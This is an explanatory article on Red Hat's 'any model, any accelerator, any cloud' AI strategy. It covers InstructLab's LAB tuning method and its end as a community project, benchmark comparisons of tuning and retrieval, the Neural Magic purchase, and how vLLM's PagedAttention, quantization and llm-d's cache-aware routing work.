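# Red Hat's "any model, any accelerator, any cloud" AI strategy

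## The argument that AI will follow Linux and hybrid cloud

Red Hat is a software company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that sells support for free software. Its products begin as open source projects, which volunteers and employees of many firms write together and anyone may copy for free. Red Hat takes a version of such a project (the "upstream"), tests it, fixes its security holes for years and charges companies for the result. SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat expands agentic AI strategy* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Red Hat offered to support particular releases of its operating system indefinitely, with a yearly renewal, for industries such as aerospace and healthcare whose equipment stays in use for decades.

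IBM bought Red Hat in July 2019 for $34 billion. When the deal closed, IBM (2019) promised to preserve Red Hat's "independence and neutrality", which mattered because many customers run Red Hat's software on the clouds of IBM's competitors. IBM (2026) reported that Red Hat's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 13 percent higher than a year earlier.

Red Hat built its business on two open source projects, Linux and Kubernetes. Linux is an operating system, the layer of software between a computer's hardware and its programs. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines. Each program is packaged in a container with everything it needs, and Kubernetes starts the containers, spreads them over the machines and restarts those that fail. OpenShift is Red Hat's commercial platform built on Kubernetes. Red Hat sells it for hybrid cloud, which means using one platform to run software across a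 company's own data centres, several public clouds and edge sites such as shops and factories.

A language model consists mainly of weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. A developer sets them in a long and costly first round of training, called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to add knowledge or skills. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. All three usually require accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) of Nvidia and AMD. A model is open-weight if its developer lets others download and run the weights, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. The strongest models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, and customers use them over a network.

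### The chain of steps

Red Hat's executives have explained piecemeal, in keynotes, essays and interviews, how they expect the company's business AI strategy to work. They expect open models to multiply and smaller ones to become good enough for particular jobs. Companies will want to run these models near their private data. Because the data are in many places and the chips come from many makers, the executives think companies will need one platform that works across all of them. Red Hat sells and supports such a platform.

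In his May 2024 keynote, which CRN's *Red Hat CEO Hicks* (2024) printed at length, Red Hat's chief executive Matt Hicks said the past year had brought an "explosion of choices". Meta had released its Llama model, the French company Mistral had followed under a licence that allows nearly any use, and researchers were collecting models and data on the website Hugging Face. He forecast that no single vendor would build AI, that it would not revolve around a "single monolithic model", that customers would be able to run it everywhere, and that it would rest on open source. In Techzine's *Red Hat sees AI and sovereignty reshaping hybrid cloud*, Ashesh Badani, the chief product officer, compared the present with the years when other public clouds grew up beside Amazon's. That market ended with a handful of giants, so the comparison supports slightly less than Hicks forecast.

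The belief in smaller models is also a forecast, and a riskier one. Hicks told his audience that models orders of magnitude smaller were matching capabilities that had once required a trillion parameters, and that some of these capabilities now ran on a laptop. Smaller models cost less to train and run, and they can be deployed in more places. In January 2025, when it completed its purchase of Neural Magic, a specialist in fast inference, Red Hat called "smaller, optimized and open source-licensed models" key to the success of AI strategies. In the same announcement, it also referred to models from one billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, so its products did not depend on small models alone.

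Open models are not necessarily small. In an essay that Red Hat published early in 2025, Chris Wright, its chief technology officer, took the stir over the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek as confirmation of the case for both open models and small ones. But DeepSeek's best-known model had 671 billion parameters, and its small versions were derived from the large one. By August 2026 the most powerful open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, had 2.8 trillion and 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). A company needs a great deal of hardware to run models of that size itself.

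In a second essay, which Red Hat published in May 2025, Wright wrote that successful AI strategies "will follow the data, wherever it lives". One motive for running a model near the data is cost. Badani described customers who would rather run their own inference than pay an outside service for every call. The other motive is control, which Red Hat calls digital sovereignty. Badani acknowledged that executives at a roundtable he attended could not agree on what the word meant. One of them suggested "control over my data, my applications, my processes, my environments", and Badani bases his argument on a similar definition. He argued that a customer who can see the source code and move between suppliers keeps control, whichever definition is adopted.

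Some people with no stake in OpenShift support this part of the argument. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Stanford HAI that a closed model behind a network interface is "the ultimate walled garden", and that leaving gets harder as the provider accumulates more of the user's history. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Red Hat and IBM signed in July 2026, argued that open weights protect customers from lock-in to one provider. Anthropic, which sells closed models, disputed other parts of the letter but acknowledged that open weights give customers greater control.

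Still, the claim that companies will act on their wish for control is a forecast. Running models close to the data can also work against Red Hat, because a company that already keeps its records in one provider's cloud may find that provider's own models the closest.

The call for a common platform is partly a forecast and partly a reflection of Red Hat's commercial interest. Brian Stevens, Red Hat's chief technology officer for AI, supported it in SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat brings AI, virtualization and hybrid cloud under one platform* (2026), an article from a paid media partner of Red Hat's annual conference. He said data scientists were each building their own infrastructure, much as software teams had done before their employers realised that "every development team can't build their own cloud". Badani argued for consistency in CRN's *Red Hat Summit 2026* (2026), pointing out that Microsoft,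 Amazon and Google each have their own tools, security models and ways of working, so a company using all three must learn each one. Companies that are still experimenting often do not know which chips will suit them, which is a reason to buy software that runs on several makes.

These arguments make a fair case for a common layer, but they don't show that a customer should buy it from Red Hat, since Kubernetes is free and other companies sell platforms built on it. Red Hat also has a commercial interest in forecasting that customers will mix suppliers. Victor Tsao, who heads Red Hat in Greater China, has divided the AI industry into five layers: energy, hardware, infrastructure software, models, and applications with agents on top. Red Hat sells the middle layer, which is most valuable when customers mix suppliers above and below it, because a company that rents one model from one cloud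 has very little to unify.

Its executives are fairly open about this. FutureCIO's *Open platforms and hybrid infrastructure, key to navigating AI demand* (2026) reports that Hicks said "I'm biased" in May 2026 before recommending a platform with an open foundation. Stevens was blunter in SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat maintains open source beats the cloud giants on AI economics* (2026), an interview segment that Red Hat sponsored. He said he wants the company to be "that one durable thing" around which everyone else builds. A customer who follows this advice swaps dependence on a model maker or a cloud for some dependence on Red Hat. That dependence is weaker because the upstream code is open and another firm could take over the support, though moving a large installation always costs money.

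### How the slogan grew

The phrase "any model, any accelerator, any cloud" is the latest version of one that Red Hat has used for years. On the day IBM completed its purchase of Red Hat, Jim Whitehurst, then Red Hat's chief executive, told staff in an email he later made public that the two companies would help customers deliver "any app, anywhere" (Whitehurst, 2019). Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, explained the reasoning in an interview with Fortune the same day. She thought big companies would end up with several clouds plus machines of their own, while some analysts expected the cloud to be a "winner take all" market (Murray, 2019). In a speech five years later, Hicks made nearly the same argument about models.

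By the 2023 conference, the phrase had become "any workload, any app, anywhere". Wright replaced this in his May 2025 essay, writing that the company's vision had evolved rather than changed, and presented the replacement as the hybrid cloud message for the AI era. Red Hat's press release that week tied the new wording to a product goal, a "universal inference platform" on which organisations could run their models without exorbitant costs.

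The new element was the accelerator. An operating system is useful partly because it hides the hardware, so developers can write a program without worrying about whose processor it will run on. AI made the choice of hardware matter again, because the speed and price of an answer depend heavily on the chip. Wright explained in Techzine's *Chris Wright* that Red Hat now treats AI "as a workload, just like applications are a workload", but one that needs hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Intel or a newcomer. The "any model" part was also recent. Wright recalled that a year earlier Red Hat's AI products had included only Granite, IBM's own family of models, and that a year before that they had included no validated models.

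In 2026 Red Hat expanded the list again to include agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out a task, calling on other software as they go. Joe Fernandes, who runs the AI business, told reporters in May that customers should be able to run "any model in any agent across any hardware and cloud environment" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *红帽的“解锁”哲学*, an article for the technology site IT168, reports that by November Red Hat's managers in China were presenting "four anys" (accelerator, cloud, model and agent) to the press (李, 2026).

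### Where model weights differ from source code

At that briefing, Tsao said that history does not repeat itself but rhymes. Red Hat turned the community's Linux into a product for companies, then did the same with Kubernetes, and is now doing it with vLLM, an open source program for inference. *Red Hat Brings Developers, Product, and Operations to the Center* (Ashley and Patience, 2026) reports that Hicks similarly called AI the third moment, after Linux and Kubernetes, when companies must ask what to build on.

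Two successes are a small sample, and Red Hat chose examples it had profited from. Open software can also succeed without giving customers much freedom. The big public clouds run largely on Linux, yet customers still complain of being locked in to them. A more serious problem is that Linux and Kubernetes are programs, while a model is mostly weights. These differences are large, and Wright conceded in early 2025 that one cannot view AI models "in quite the same way" as open source software.

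If Linux mishandles a file, a programmer can read the source code, find the faulty lines and correct them. Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that dealing with the risks of these systems will require seeing inside them "much more clearly than we can today". He was writing about the companies that build the models, and users who have only the weights know even less. Landay said that releasing the weights is "open distribution" and does not make a model open, because you still cannot see what it was trained on or why it behaves as it does.

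Wright has a reasonable answer to this. Open source licences commonly define source code as the preferred form for making changes. Wright argued that a model's training data do not fit that description, because the data are vast and any single item has only a faint and indirect connection to the finished weights. In practice, people who improve models fine-tune the weights and never touch the original data. He therefore set Red Hat's minimum for "open source AI" at openly licensed weights combined with open source software, and said he was not attempting a formal definition. The company's own journal, Red Hat Research Quarterly (2025), said he had "smartly sidestepped" the problem. Wright's minimum is enough for a bank that wants to adapt a model to its own documents, but not for an outsider who wants to check what the model learned and from whom. Such outside checking is a good part of why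 people came to trust Linux.

Changes to a model are also harder to combine than changes to Linux. Linux grew because thousands of people could each send in a patch, a short and readable list of changed lines, and a maintainer could merge the good ones. Fine-tuning instead changes a model's weights, which a maintainer cannot read in the same way. If one team's training changes a base model's weights from *w* to *w + a*, and another team's changes them to *w + b*, anyone can compute *w + a + b*. But nobody has trained that model, and because a network's answers do not depend on its weights in a simple additive way, adding *b* may spoil what the first team's training taught the model. Researchers have merging methods that sometimes work. Software merges can fail too, but a reviewer can read both code changes and find the conflict.

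Hicks raised this problem himself in the 2024 keynote. He said anyone can download and fine-tune a model, but "your work can't really be combined with the person sitting next" to you. He was introducing InstructLab, a project meant to avoid the problem by collecting people's examples instead of their altered weights.

AI models differ most from Linux in cost. A student with a laptop can write a useful patch for Linux, whereas "pretraining models from scratch is limited to a few very large organizations", as Fernandes put it in May 2026. This difference matters most for the forecast that open models will keep multiplying. If a company closes an open source program, users can keep developing the last open version, but if a company stops releasing open-weight models, users can keep and fine-tune the last one but cannot afford to build its successor. The supply therefore depends on a few rich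 firms continuing to give their work away, which they may not do. Fierce Network's *Red Hat's CTO keeps an 'open' mind on AI* noted that Meta, whose Llama Hicks had praised as a "tectonic shift", was apparently turning towards proprietary models. Amodei, who has an interest of his own here, told Fortune (2026) that open models only partly relieve the concentration of economic power, since someone must still pay for the computing that trains and runs them.

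Red Hat's main reply is to apply the analogy to the software around the models rather than the models themselves. Wright wrote in May 2025 that proprietary models may have taken an early lead, but open ecosystems had "certainly taken over", especially in the supporting software. The comparison with Linux is much stronger there, because an inference program is ordinary source code that people can read, patch and merge, and rival firms have reason to share the cost of writing it. Even closed laboratories contribute. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to other programs, and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, while OpenAI donated a format for giving agents their instructions.

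If the openness lies in the software, Red Hat's case no longer depends on open models winning. It does depend on customers running models themselves, which they can do only if the owner makes the weights available to them. Wright conceded to Techzine that the world is "not all open source", and Red Hat wants open and proprietary models to work side by side on its platform. But when a closed model runs only on its owner's machines, the platform can only pass requests to it, and the owner still chooses the accelerator and the cloud.

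## Tuning small models with InstructLab

In 2024 Red Hat still hoped that models could be developed the way Linux had been. InstructLab, which it launched with IBM that May, combined a set of programs for fine-tuning language models with a community that would use them to improve one model together. Hicks had said in his keynote that separately tuned models were difficult to combine. CRN reported that he also said tuning required a background in data science, which excluded most people with knowledge worth adding. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, pointed out that improvements appeared as forks, which are separate copies of a model, so users had to pick one copy and do without the improvements in the others. Communities had no agreed way to review or distribute these copies.

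A contributor to InstructLab wrote a short text file of sample questions and answers, plus a second file naming the source of the material. Reviewers could read these files and reject bad ones. The project's software then expanded the accepted examples into a large training set and tuned a single model on all of it. The commentary *InstructLab* (2024), by RedMonk, an analyst firm whose customers include IBM and Red Hat, compared a contribution to a pull request, the usual way to propose a change to open source code. In its launch explainer, Red Hat (2024) particularly invited experts in non-technical fields and suggested topics from Beyoncé to professional law.

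### Private tuning and a public model

A company could use InstructLab privately and keep ownership of both its data and the tuned model. Hicks suggested that the company's old support cases could supply the knowledge, and that the way a service representative works with them could supply the skill.

Members of the public could instead send their examples to the project, which would build them into IBM's Granite models. IBM put those models under an open source licence at the launch. Hicks promised to add contributions "in days, not months", and according to the explainer, the improved model would be released regularly.

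Red Hat sold InstructLab as part of Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI (RHEL AI), which was originally as much for changing models as for running them. In the press release for the preview version, Red Hat (2024) described a single image that a customer could start on a server with Nvidia, AMD or Intel accelerators. The image contained Linux, the Granite models and a supported version of InstructLab. The subscription included indemnification, a promise to cover certain legal claims over the models. Customers with many machines could run the same tools in OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for AI work on clusters.

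Red Hat said that "anyone" could take part, though this was truer of writing examples than of using the software. In its getting-started guide, Red Hat expected users to know Python tools and the command line, and to have CUDA (Nvidia's software for computing on its chips) or something similar. The tools ran on a laptop, but only at a scale suited to trying out a contribution.

### From a few examples to a trained model

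*LAB* (Sudalairaj, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2024) describes Large-scale Alignment for chatBots, the method that InstructLab uses. For example, suppose a company that makes industrial pumps wants a small model to help its support staff.

The company starts with a taxonomy, a tree that sorts what the model should learn. Its main branches are knowledge, foundational skills (maths, coding, language and reasoning) and compositional skills, which combine the other two. Each leaf stands for one task and holds one to three examples written by hand, though InstructLab asked public contributors of skills for at least five question-and-answer pairs. The pump maker adds a knowledge leaf with its service manuals, closed support cases and a sample question such as "What does fault code E41 mean?", with the answer "Low inlet pressure". It also adds a compositional skill for answering a customer's fault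 report, with a few good replies. It doesn't need to write examples for the foundational skills, which come from public datasets.

A handful of examples is too little to train on, so a larger model, the teacher, multiplies them. The researchers used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral. For skills, the teacher works in four stages, with separate instructions for each:

1. It writes new questions in the manner of the examples. One might be "My pump cuts out after twenty minutes and shows E41. What should I check?"
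2. It filters the questions, removing those that are irrelevant, harmful or beyond what a language model can answer. "Is the replacement seal in your warehouse today?" would go.
3. It answers the questions that remain.
4. It grades each answer from 1 to 3. A reply that wrongly blames the motor gets 1, and "Clean the strainer" gets 2. A reply that also explains how a blocked strainer lowers the pressure gets 3. The software discards wrong and irrelevant answers.

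Earlier methods showed the teacher examples drawn at random from the whole pool. Sudalairaj and colleagues argued that the teacher's output then clusters around the most common kinds of task and includes few rare ones. LAB takes examples from one leaf at a time, so fault reports get their own share of the data.

Mixtral was not trained on the pump maker's manuals, so for the knowledge branch the software also supplies the documents. The teacher generates questions and answers from the text, then checks that each answer is faithful to it. This check cannot catch errors in the manuals themselves, and the teacher may miss some of its own mistakes.

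The small model, or student, then trains on the finished pairs. Training adjusts its weights *θ* to reduce the sum of −log Pr(answer | question; *θ*) over all pairs, which makes the teacher's answers more probable. In the first phase, knowledge tuning, the student trains on short answers, such as the meaning of E41, then on longer ones, such as the full history of a repair, together with the foundational skills. In the second phase, skills tuning, it learns to write replies to customers. A network that trains on new material tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. LAB therefore replays earlier data at each later step, so the student still trains on E41 while it learns to write replies.

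### The 2024 results

Sudalairaj and colleagues generated 1.2 million samples, split almost evenly between knowledge and skills. They used these samples to tune Mistral-7B into Merlinite-7B and Meta's Llama-2-13B into Labradorite-13B. They then compared each with other tuned versions of the same base model on benchmarks including MT-Bench, in which another model rates conversations out of ten; MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects; and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

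| Model | Base model | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlinite-7B (LAB) | Mistral-7B | 7.66 | 64.88 | 44.58 |
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral-7B | 7.34 | 61.07 | 34.04 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | 6.84 | 60.37 | 41.85 |
| Labradorite-13B (LAB) | Llama-2-13B | 7.23 | 58.89 | 40.11 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama-2-13B | 7.20 | 54.83 | 43.75 |
| Orca-2 | Llama-2-13B | 6.15 | 60.37 | 48.22 |

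Merlinite beat both of its rivals on all three tests. Labradorite did less well, finishing barely ahead of WizardLM in conversation and well behind Orca-2 in maths. Zephyr, WizardLM and Orca-2 had all been trained using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The makers of closed models typically forbid customers from using them to improve other models, so it mattered to a company like Red Hat that an open teacher model could produce comparable results. The researchers used MMLU and MT-Bench to decide which saved version of the student model to keep, which probably inflated their scores on those two tests.

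These all test general chat, knowledge and reasoning. None of the questions came from a company's own documents, and none of the rival models was large. The results therefore do not show that the pump maker's student model would answer questions about pumps better than a large model, and Red Hat's case for small models depends on that claim.

Red Hat's AI Innovation team returned to the method in December 2024. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found that LAB's sequence of phases was unnecessary. When they trained Granite 7B on all the data at once, it scored 0.53 on MMLU and 6.77 on MT-Bench, against 0.52 and 6.76 with phases, and needed only about half as many samples. They ran each experiment with a single random seed, so the small differences in score mean little, but the reduction in samples is substantial. They also claim in the introduction that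 tuned small models can match or exceed proprietary ones in specialised areas, but their experiments did not test this.

### Tuning, retrieval and larger models

Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, is a simpler way for a company to have a model use its documents. Software searches the documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The pump maker could index its manuals without training a model, and replace a manual on the day it changed. RedMonk described InstructLab as a complement to retrieval, and Red Hat's *What is InstructLab?* recommended using the two together. Later tests mostly support that advice.

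In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), Han, Kim and colleagues at Stanford, MIT and the University of Washington compared four existing ways of generating synthetic data. LAB was not among them, though one produced question-and-answer pairs much as LAB does. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on up to 700 million tokens (words or pieces of words) derived from 265 long texts, then asked it 4,609 questions about the texts. With all four methods, accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval, even with a 70-billion-parameter teacher model. Their new recipe, which mixes question-and-answer pairs with rewritten documents, beat retrieval in five of six settings, by 2.6 percent on average. When the tuned models also used retrieval, they scored 9.1 percent above retrieval alone.

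The same experiments give a reason not to choose the very smallest models. Han and colleagues estimated that a model with 14 billion parameters needs about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text to match retrieval, while a model with 1.7 billion parameters needs 813 times as much.

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, ran a test at IBM that is closer to the pump maker's situation. They asked Mistral-7B questions about an IBM manual for data storage systems. With retrieval, the untuned model answered 71.8 percent correctly and the best tuned version 86.6 percent. Without retrieval, the tuned version scored 73.8 percent, and its lead over the untuned model with retrieval was well within the margin of error. Tuning helped most when retrieval had fetched the wrong passages, raising accuracy on those questions from 54 to 79 percent.

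On a set of general articles, however, two older methods that rely on synthetic questions and answers reduced the model's accuracy with retrieval from 50.4 percent to 43.2 and 38.8 percent. Bhushan and colleagues traced the drop to uneven data, as the teacher had written many questions about some ideas and few about others. The tuned models then tended to give the more common answer even when the retrieved passage contained the right one. If the pump maker's synthetic data covered strainers far more often than seals, its model might misdiagnose a worn seal as a strainer problem.

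The method that succeeded in both tests is also relevant to Hicks's complaint that separate training runs cannot be combined. Let *w* again be the weights of a base model, and *a* the change that taught it to follow instructions. Bhushan and colleagues trained the base model on the manual to get a second change, *b*, and then used *w + a + αb*. They tried several values of *α* up to 1 and kept the one that worked best. So adding two changes can be useful, at least when one contains knowledge and the other general behaviour. But the best *α* depends heavily on the data, and the researchers have no theory for choosing it, so pooling the work of thousands of strangers this way would be much harder.

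None of these experiments compared a tuned small model with a much larger one. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, from May 2025, made that comparison for one business task, generating workflows in a structured format. Fine-tuning a small model improved quality by 10 percent on average over prompting large ones. However, a task with a fixed output format suits fine-tuning well, and large models have improved a lot since. Red Hat's claim is plausible for narrow, repetitive jobs like this one, but there is little evidence for it in more open-ended work such as handling support cases.

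### The end of the community project

By spring 2025, the Red Hat AI Innovation Team's *InstructLab Research* was presenting InstructLab as a way to turn any small model into a specialist for a company's own use. Red Hat was still investing in it that May, when it announced support for Spanish, German, French and Italian, let customers bring their own teacher models, and opened a hosted version on IBM's cloud.

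Less than four months later, on 2 September 2025, InstructLab announced that it was splitting up the project. The synthetic data generator would continue as SDG Hub and the training software as Training Hub, both run by Red Hat's AI Innovation team. The project thanked people who had contributed knowledge, but named no new home for the taxonomy to which they had sent it. The taxonomy repository was archived on 9 September, according to a notice on *Triaging contributions*, the project's guide for reviewers. An archived repository stays readable but accepts no changes, so the public could no longer contribute to a shared Granite model through it. The project also archived its core package.

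The project's stated reason for dividing the software was that separate components would be easier to maintain and could develop at their own pace. That is a good reason for the split, but it does not explain why public contributions stopped, and any explanation of that is inference.

One likely cause is the work of reviewing contributions. *OneShield* (2025), which describes an IBM tool for screening content, reports that a team of about ten people checked contributions for violations of the code of conduct. The tool had screened more than 1,200 pull requests, and the team confirmed potential violations in about a hundred of them (8.25 percent). Accuracy was harder to check than conduct because it requires reviewers who know the subject, such as law or medicine, and InstructLab had invited contributions on almost any subject.

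Incentives probably mattered as well. A company that fixes a fault in Linux has good reason to submit the patch, because otherwise it must reapply the fix to each new version. The pump maker would gain much less from teaching a public model about its pumps, and it might help a competitor. Its most useful knowledge is in support cases that it would never publish. At the launch, RedMonk doubted whether employers would welcome contributions to shared models, since the industry lacked the licences and procedures to manage rights in them. By 2025 Red Hat had also put inference at the centre of its AI business, so it had less reason to maintain a community around tuning.

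Red Hat kept the tools for specialists. Its *New features and enhancements* lists both hubs among the components of OpenShift AI 3.0, along with Docling, a program that turns PDFs and other documents into clean text. Training Hub still supports LAB's phases and adds a newer technique to counter forgetting. In a post on the new design, Red Hat addressed "AI experts and ML practitioners" and told customers that their own data scientists and engineers would supply the expertise. There have also been attempts to reach non-experts, such as a graphical interface for building data pipelines that was promised in a talk at DevConf.US (2025), though the organisers recommended the session for people with advanced knowledge.

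The hardware requirements also suggest that the users are professionals. Red Hat's *Generate synthetic data* estimates that its more thorough procedures take 13 to 15 hours to process 266 articles on four Nvidia H100 accelerators, with an OpenAI open-weight model as the teacher. Simpler procedures take less than half an hour but produce one summary per document instead of fifty.

Red Hat has continued to develop this software. In September, Bitan (2026) explained in *Distributed training on OpenShift AI 3.4 with Kubeflow Trainer v2* how the latest version simplifies training across many machines. Red Hat still recommends small tuned models, now as components of agents. It also suggests using its data generator, SDG Hub, to write test questions for retrieval systems, which involves no tuning (Red Hat, 2026).

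## The move to inference

Red Hat turned towards inference while it was still promoting InstructLab. On 12 November 2024 it agreed to buy Neural Magic, a startup in Somerville, Massachusetts, that made models cheaper to run. The price is not public. According to TechTarget (2025), Neural Magic had about 40 employees and had raised $55 million in venture funding. Wright told Techzine that the company had first tried to make ordinary processors run predictive models as fast as GPUs. After the boom in generative AI began in late 2022, it switched to GPUs and became a leading contributor to vLLM, which had started at UC Berkeley.

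Red Hat already depended on vLLM, which both RHEL AI and OpenShift AI used by default to run models, according to Red Hat's *FAQ* on the purchase. Through the deal, Red Hat therefore gained engineers with influence over a project its products needed. It also brought in Brian Stevens, then Neural Magic's chief executive.

When the deal closed in January 2025, Red Hat still listed InstructLab as one of the three parts of its AI range. By May its emphasis had shifted to inference. Wright wrote in an essay for Red Hat that people should start "looking beyond models", because models without inference are "just collections of data". That week the company launched Red Hat AI Inference Server, a supported version of vLLM with Neural Magic's compression tools, along with the llm-d project, which spreads vLLM across many machines. The Inference Server runs on other companies' versions of Linux and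 Kubernetes, so customers can buy it without OpenShift. Red Hat released Red Hat AI 3, a new major version of the whole range, in late 2025, followed by version 3.4 in May 2026 and 3.5 in September.

Fernandes explained the change more fully when he presented version 3.4. According to SiliconANGLE, he told reporters that companies mostly connect existing models to their own data. That is closer to retrieval than to the tuning Red Hat had promoted two years before. He also expected AI agents to increase demand for inference "exponentially".

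Some evidence supports his point about agents. *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have* (Hess, 2026), an IBM Research article, describes data from 219 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request contained about 195,000 tokens and produced an answer of only 317 tokens. An agent sends many such requests to finish one task, so customers who pay an outside provider by the token quickly notice the cost. *From token consumer to token provider* (Rawls, 2026), a Red Hat article, begins its case for running one's own models with these bills.

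### How vLLM serves more people with one chip

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token it has read or written, it computes two lists of numbers, the key and the value, which it uses again for each later token. Serving software stores these lists in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

It takes up a surprising amount of room. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, the paper that introduced vLLM, worked out the size for OPT-13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. The model has 40 layers, and in each layer the key and the value contain 5,120 numbers of two bytes each. One token therefore needs

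2 × 5,120 × 40 × 2 bytes ≈ 800 KB,

and a conversation of 2,048 tokens, the longest that the model can handle, needs about 1.6 GB. The researchers used an accelerator with 40 GB of memory. The weights took 26 GB, which left about 12 GB for the cache, or room for 15,700 tokens.

Earlier programs could not predict how long an answer would be, so for each conversation they set aside one continuous block of memory large enough for the longest possible one. On this accelerator, only seven conversations would fit, even if most ended after a few hundred tokens. In the systems Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20 to 38 percent of the cache memory held useful data.

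PagedAttention, the method behind vLLM, uses a technique from operating systems. It divides the cache into pages of 16 tokens, assigns a page only when a conversation needs one, and keeps a table of where each conversation's pages are. No conversation wastes more than 15 places. If the pump maker's support staff hold conversations of 300 tokens each, every conversation takes 19 pages, or 304 places, so 51 fit where seven did before. Conversations that open with the same instructions can also share the pages that hold those instructions.

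Fitting in more conversations matters because the chip can process them as a batch. To produce a single token, the chip has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. If it works on 51 conversations together, it fetches the weights once and produces 51 tokens. After every token, vLLM removes finished conversations from the batch and adds waiting ones. An earlier system, Orca, introduced this kind of scheduling, but it ran out of memory for the cache too soon to benefit fully.

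Kwon and colleagues reported that vLLM handled two to four times as much work as the best existing systems at the same speed of response. The code for Orca, one of those systems, was not public, so they compared vLLM with their own versions of it. They told one version the length of every answer in advance, which a real system could not know. vLLM still handled 1.7 to 2.7 times as many requests as that version on a set of realistic conversations. The gain was smaller when memory was plentiful, as with short conversations on eight large accelerators. Paging also slowed one step of the computation by 20 to 26 percent, but the larger batches more than made up for it.

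The way other programs connect to vLLM matters as much to Red Hat's slogan as vLLM's speed. vLLM accepts requests in an extended form of OpenAI's format regardless of the model or chip in use, so a programmer can change either without rewriting the application, although a new model may well need different instructions.

### Fitting a model into less memory

Neural Magic's other speciality was compression. One technique, sparsification, removes weights that contribute little. The more widely used one, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB, more than the 80 GB on an Nvidia H100 accelerator. At 4 bits, or half a byte, the same model needs 35 GB plus a little overhead, so it fits on one H100 with more than half the memory free for the KV cache.

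The simplest method is rounding. The software takes a group of weights, often 128 of them, and divides the range between the smallest and the largest into equal steps. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* levels, so the size of a step is

*s* = (max − min) / (2^*b* − 1).

If the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.30, 4 bits give 16 levels at intervals of 0.04, and a weight of 0.11 becomes 0.10. But if the group also contains one weight of 3.0, the interval grows to 0.22 and the 0.11 becomes 0.14. Better methods run sample text through the model and adjust the weights to offset these rounding errors. Red Hat maintains LLM Compressor, an open source library that implements several of these methods.

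Neural Magic's researchers, by then at Red Hat, tested how much this reduces accuracy. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The table shows the memory each model's weights need and the percentage of its original score it kept on the harder of two sets of academic tests. Results above 100 percent are noise.

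| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Score kept at 8 bits (floating point) | Score kept at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 101.2% | 96.1% |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | about 203 GB | 99.9% | 98.9% |

On the easier set, even the smallest model kept 98.7 percent at 4 bits. The worst result came from a reasoning model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which kept 93.5 percent. The team did not test languages other than English in any depth. It also works for a company that sells compressed models, so independent results are useful.

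Tests of 4-bit compression are mostly reassuring about large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, gives a loss of 0.6 points for a model with 375 billion parameters and 1.1 points for one with 32 billion. However, its tests used short inputs and do not establish accuracy at full length, where coding agents mostly operate. *ReQAT* (2026) reports larger losses. Plain 4-bit rounding lowered the score of a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters by about six points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and by roughly twice as much when the software also rounded the numbers that pass between layers. Kurtić and colleagues had lost less than a point on what appears to be the same model, using a more careful method and a different 4-bit format, though they tested it on fewer problems. A company should therefore test the particular compressed version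 it plans to use.

Compression also saves time. Red Hat Developer (2026) describes a test of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on two H100s under heavy load. Going from 16 to 8 bits tripled the model's input processing speed and cut the wait for the first token from over 30 seconds to about 4.8. Much of this improvement probably came from the extra room for the KV cache. The two chips have 160 GB of memory between them, so the 16-bit weights leave 20 GB for the cache, while the 8-bit weights leave 90 GB.

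### Spreading the work with llm-d

A company with thousands of users or agents needs to run many copies of a model, or a model too large for one machine. Kubernetes normally handles heavy traffic by starting identical copies of a program and sending requests to each in turn. This works for a website, where any copy can answer any request equally well. But with a language model, the copy that answered a user's last message still has the conversation in its KV cache, and any other copy would have to process the whole conversation again. With ten copies taking turns, a follow-up message has about a one in ten chance of reaching the copy that has the conversation cached.

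llm-d adds cache-aware routing, which sends a request to the machine that already holds the longest matching beginning. For agents the saving can be very large. In the Claude Code data that Hess described, 96 percent of the main agent's requests repeated at least 90 percent of an earlier request word for word. With the cache at hand, a request of 195,000 tokens leaves fewer than 20,000 to read. The router must also watch how busy each machine is, since sending everyone to the same warm cache would create a queue.

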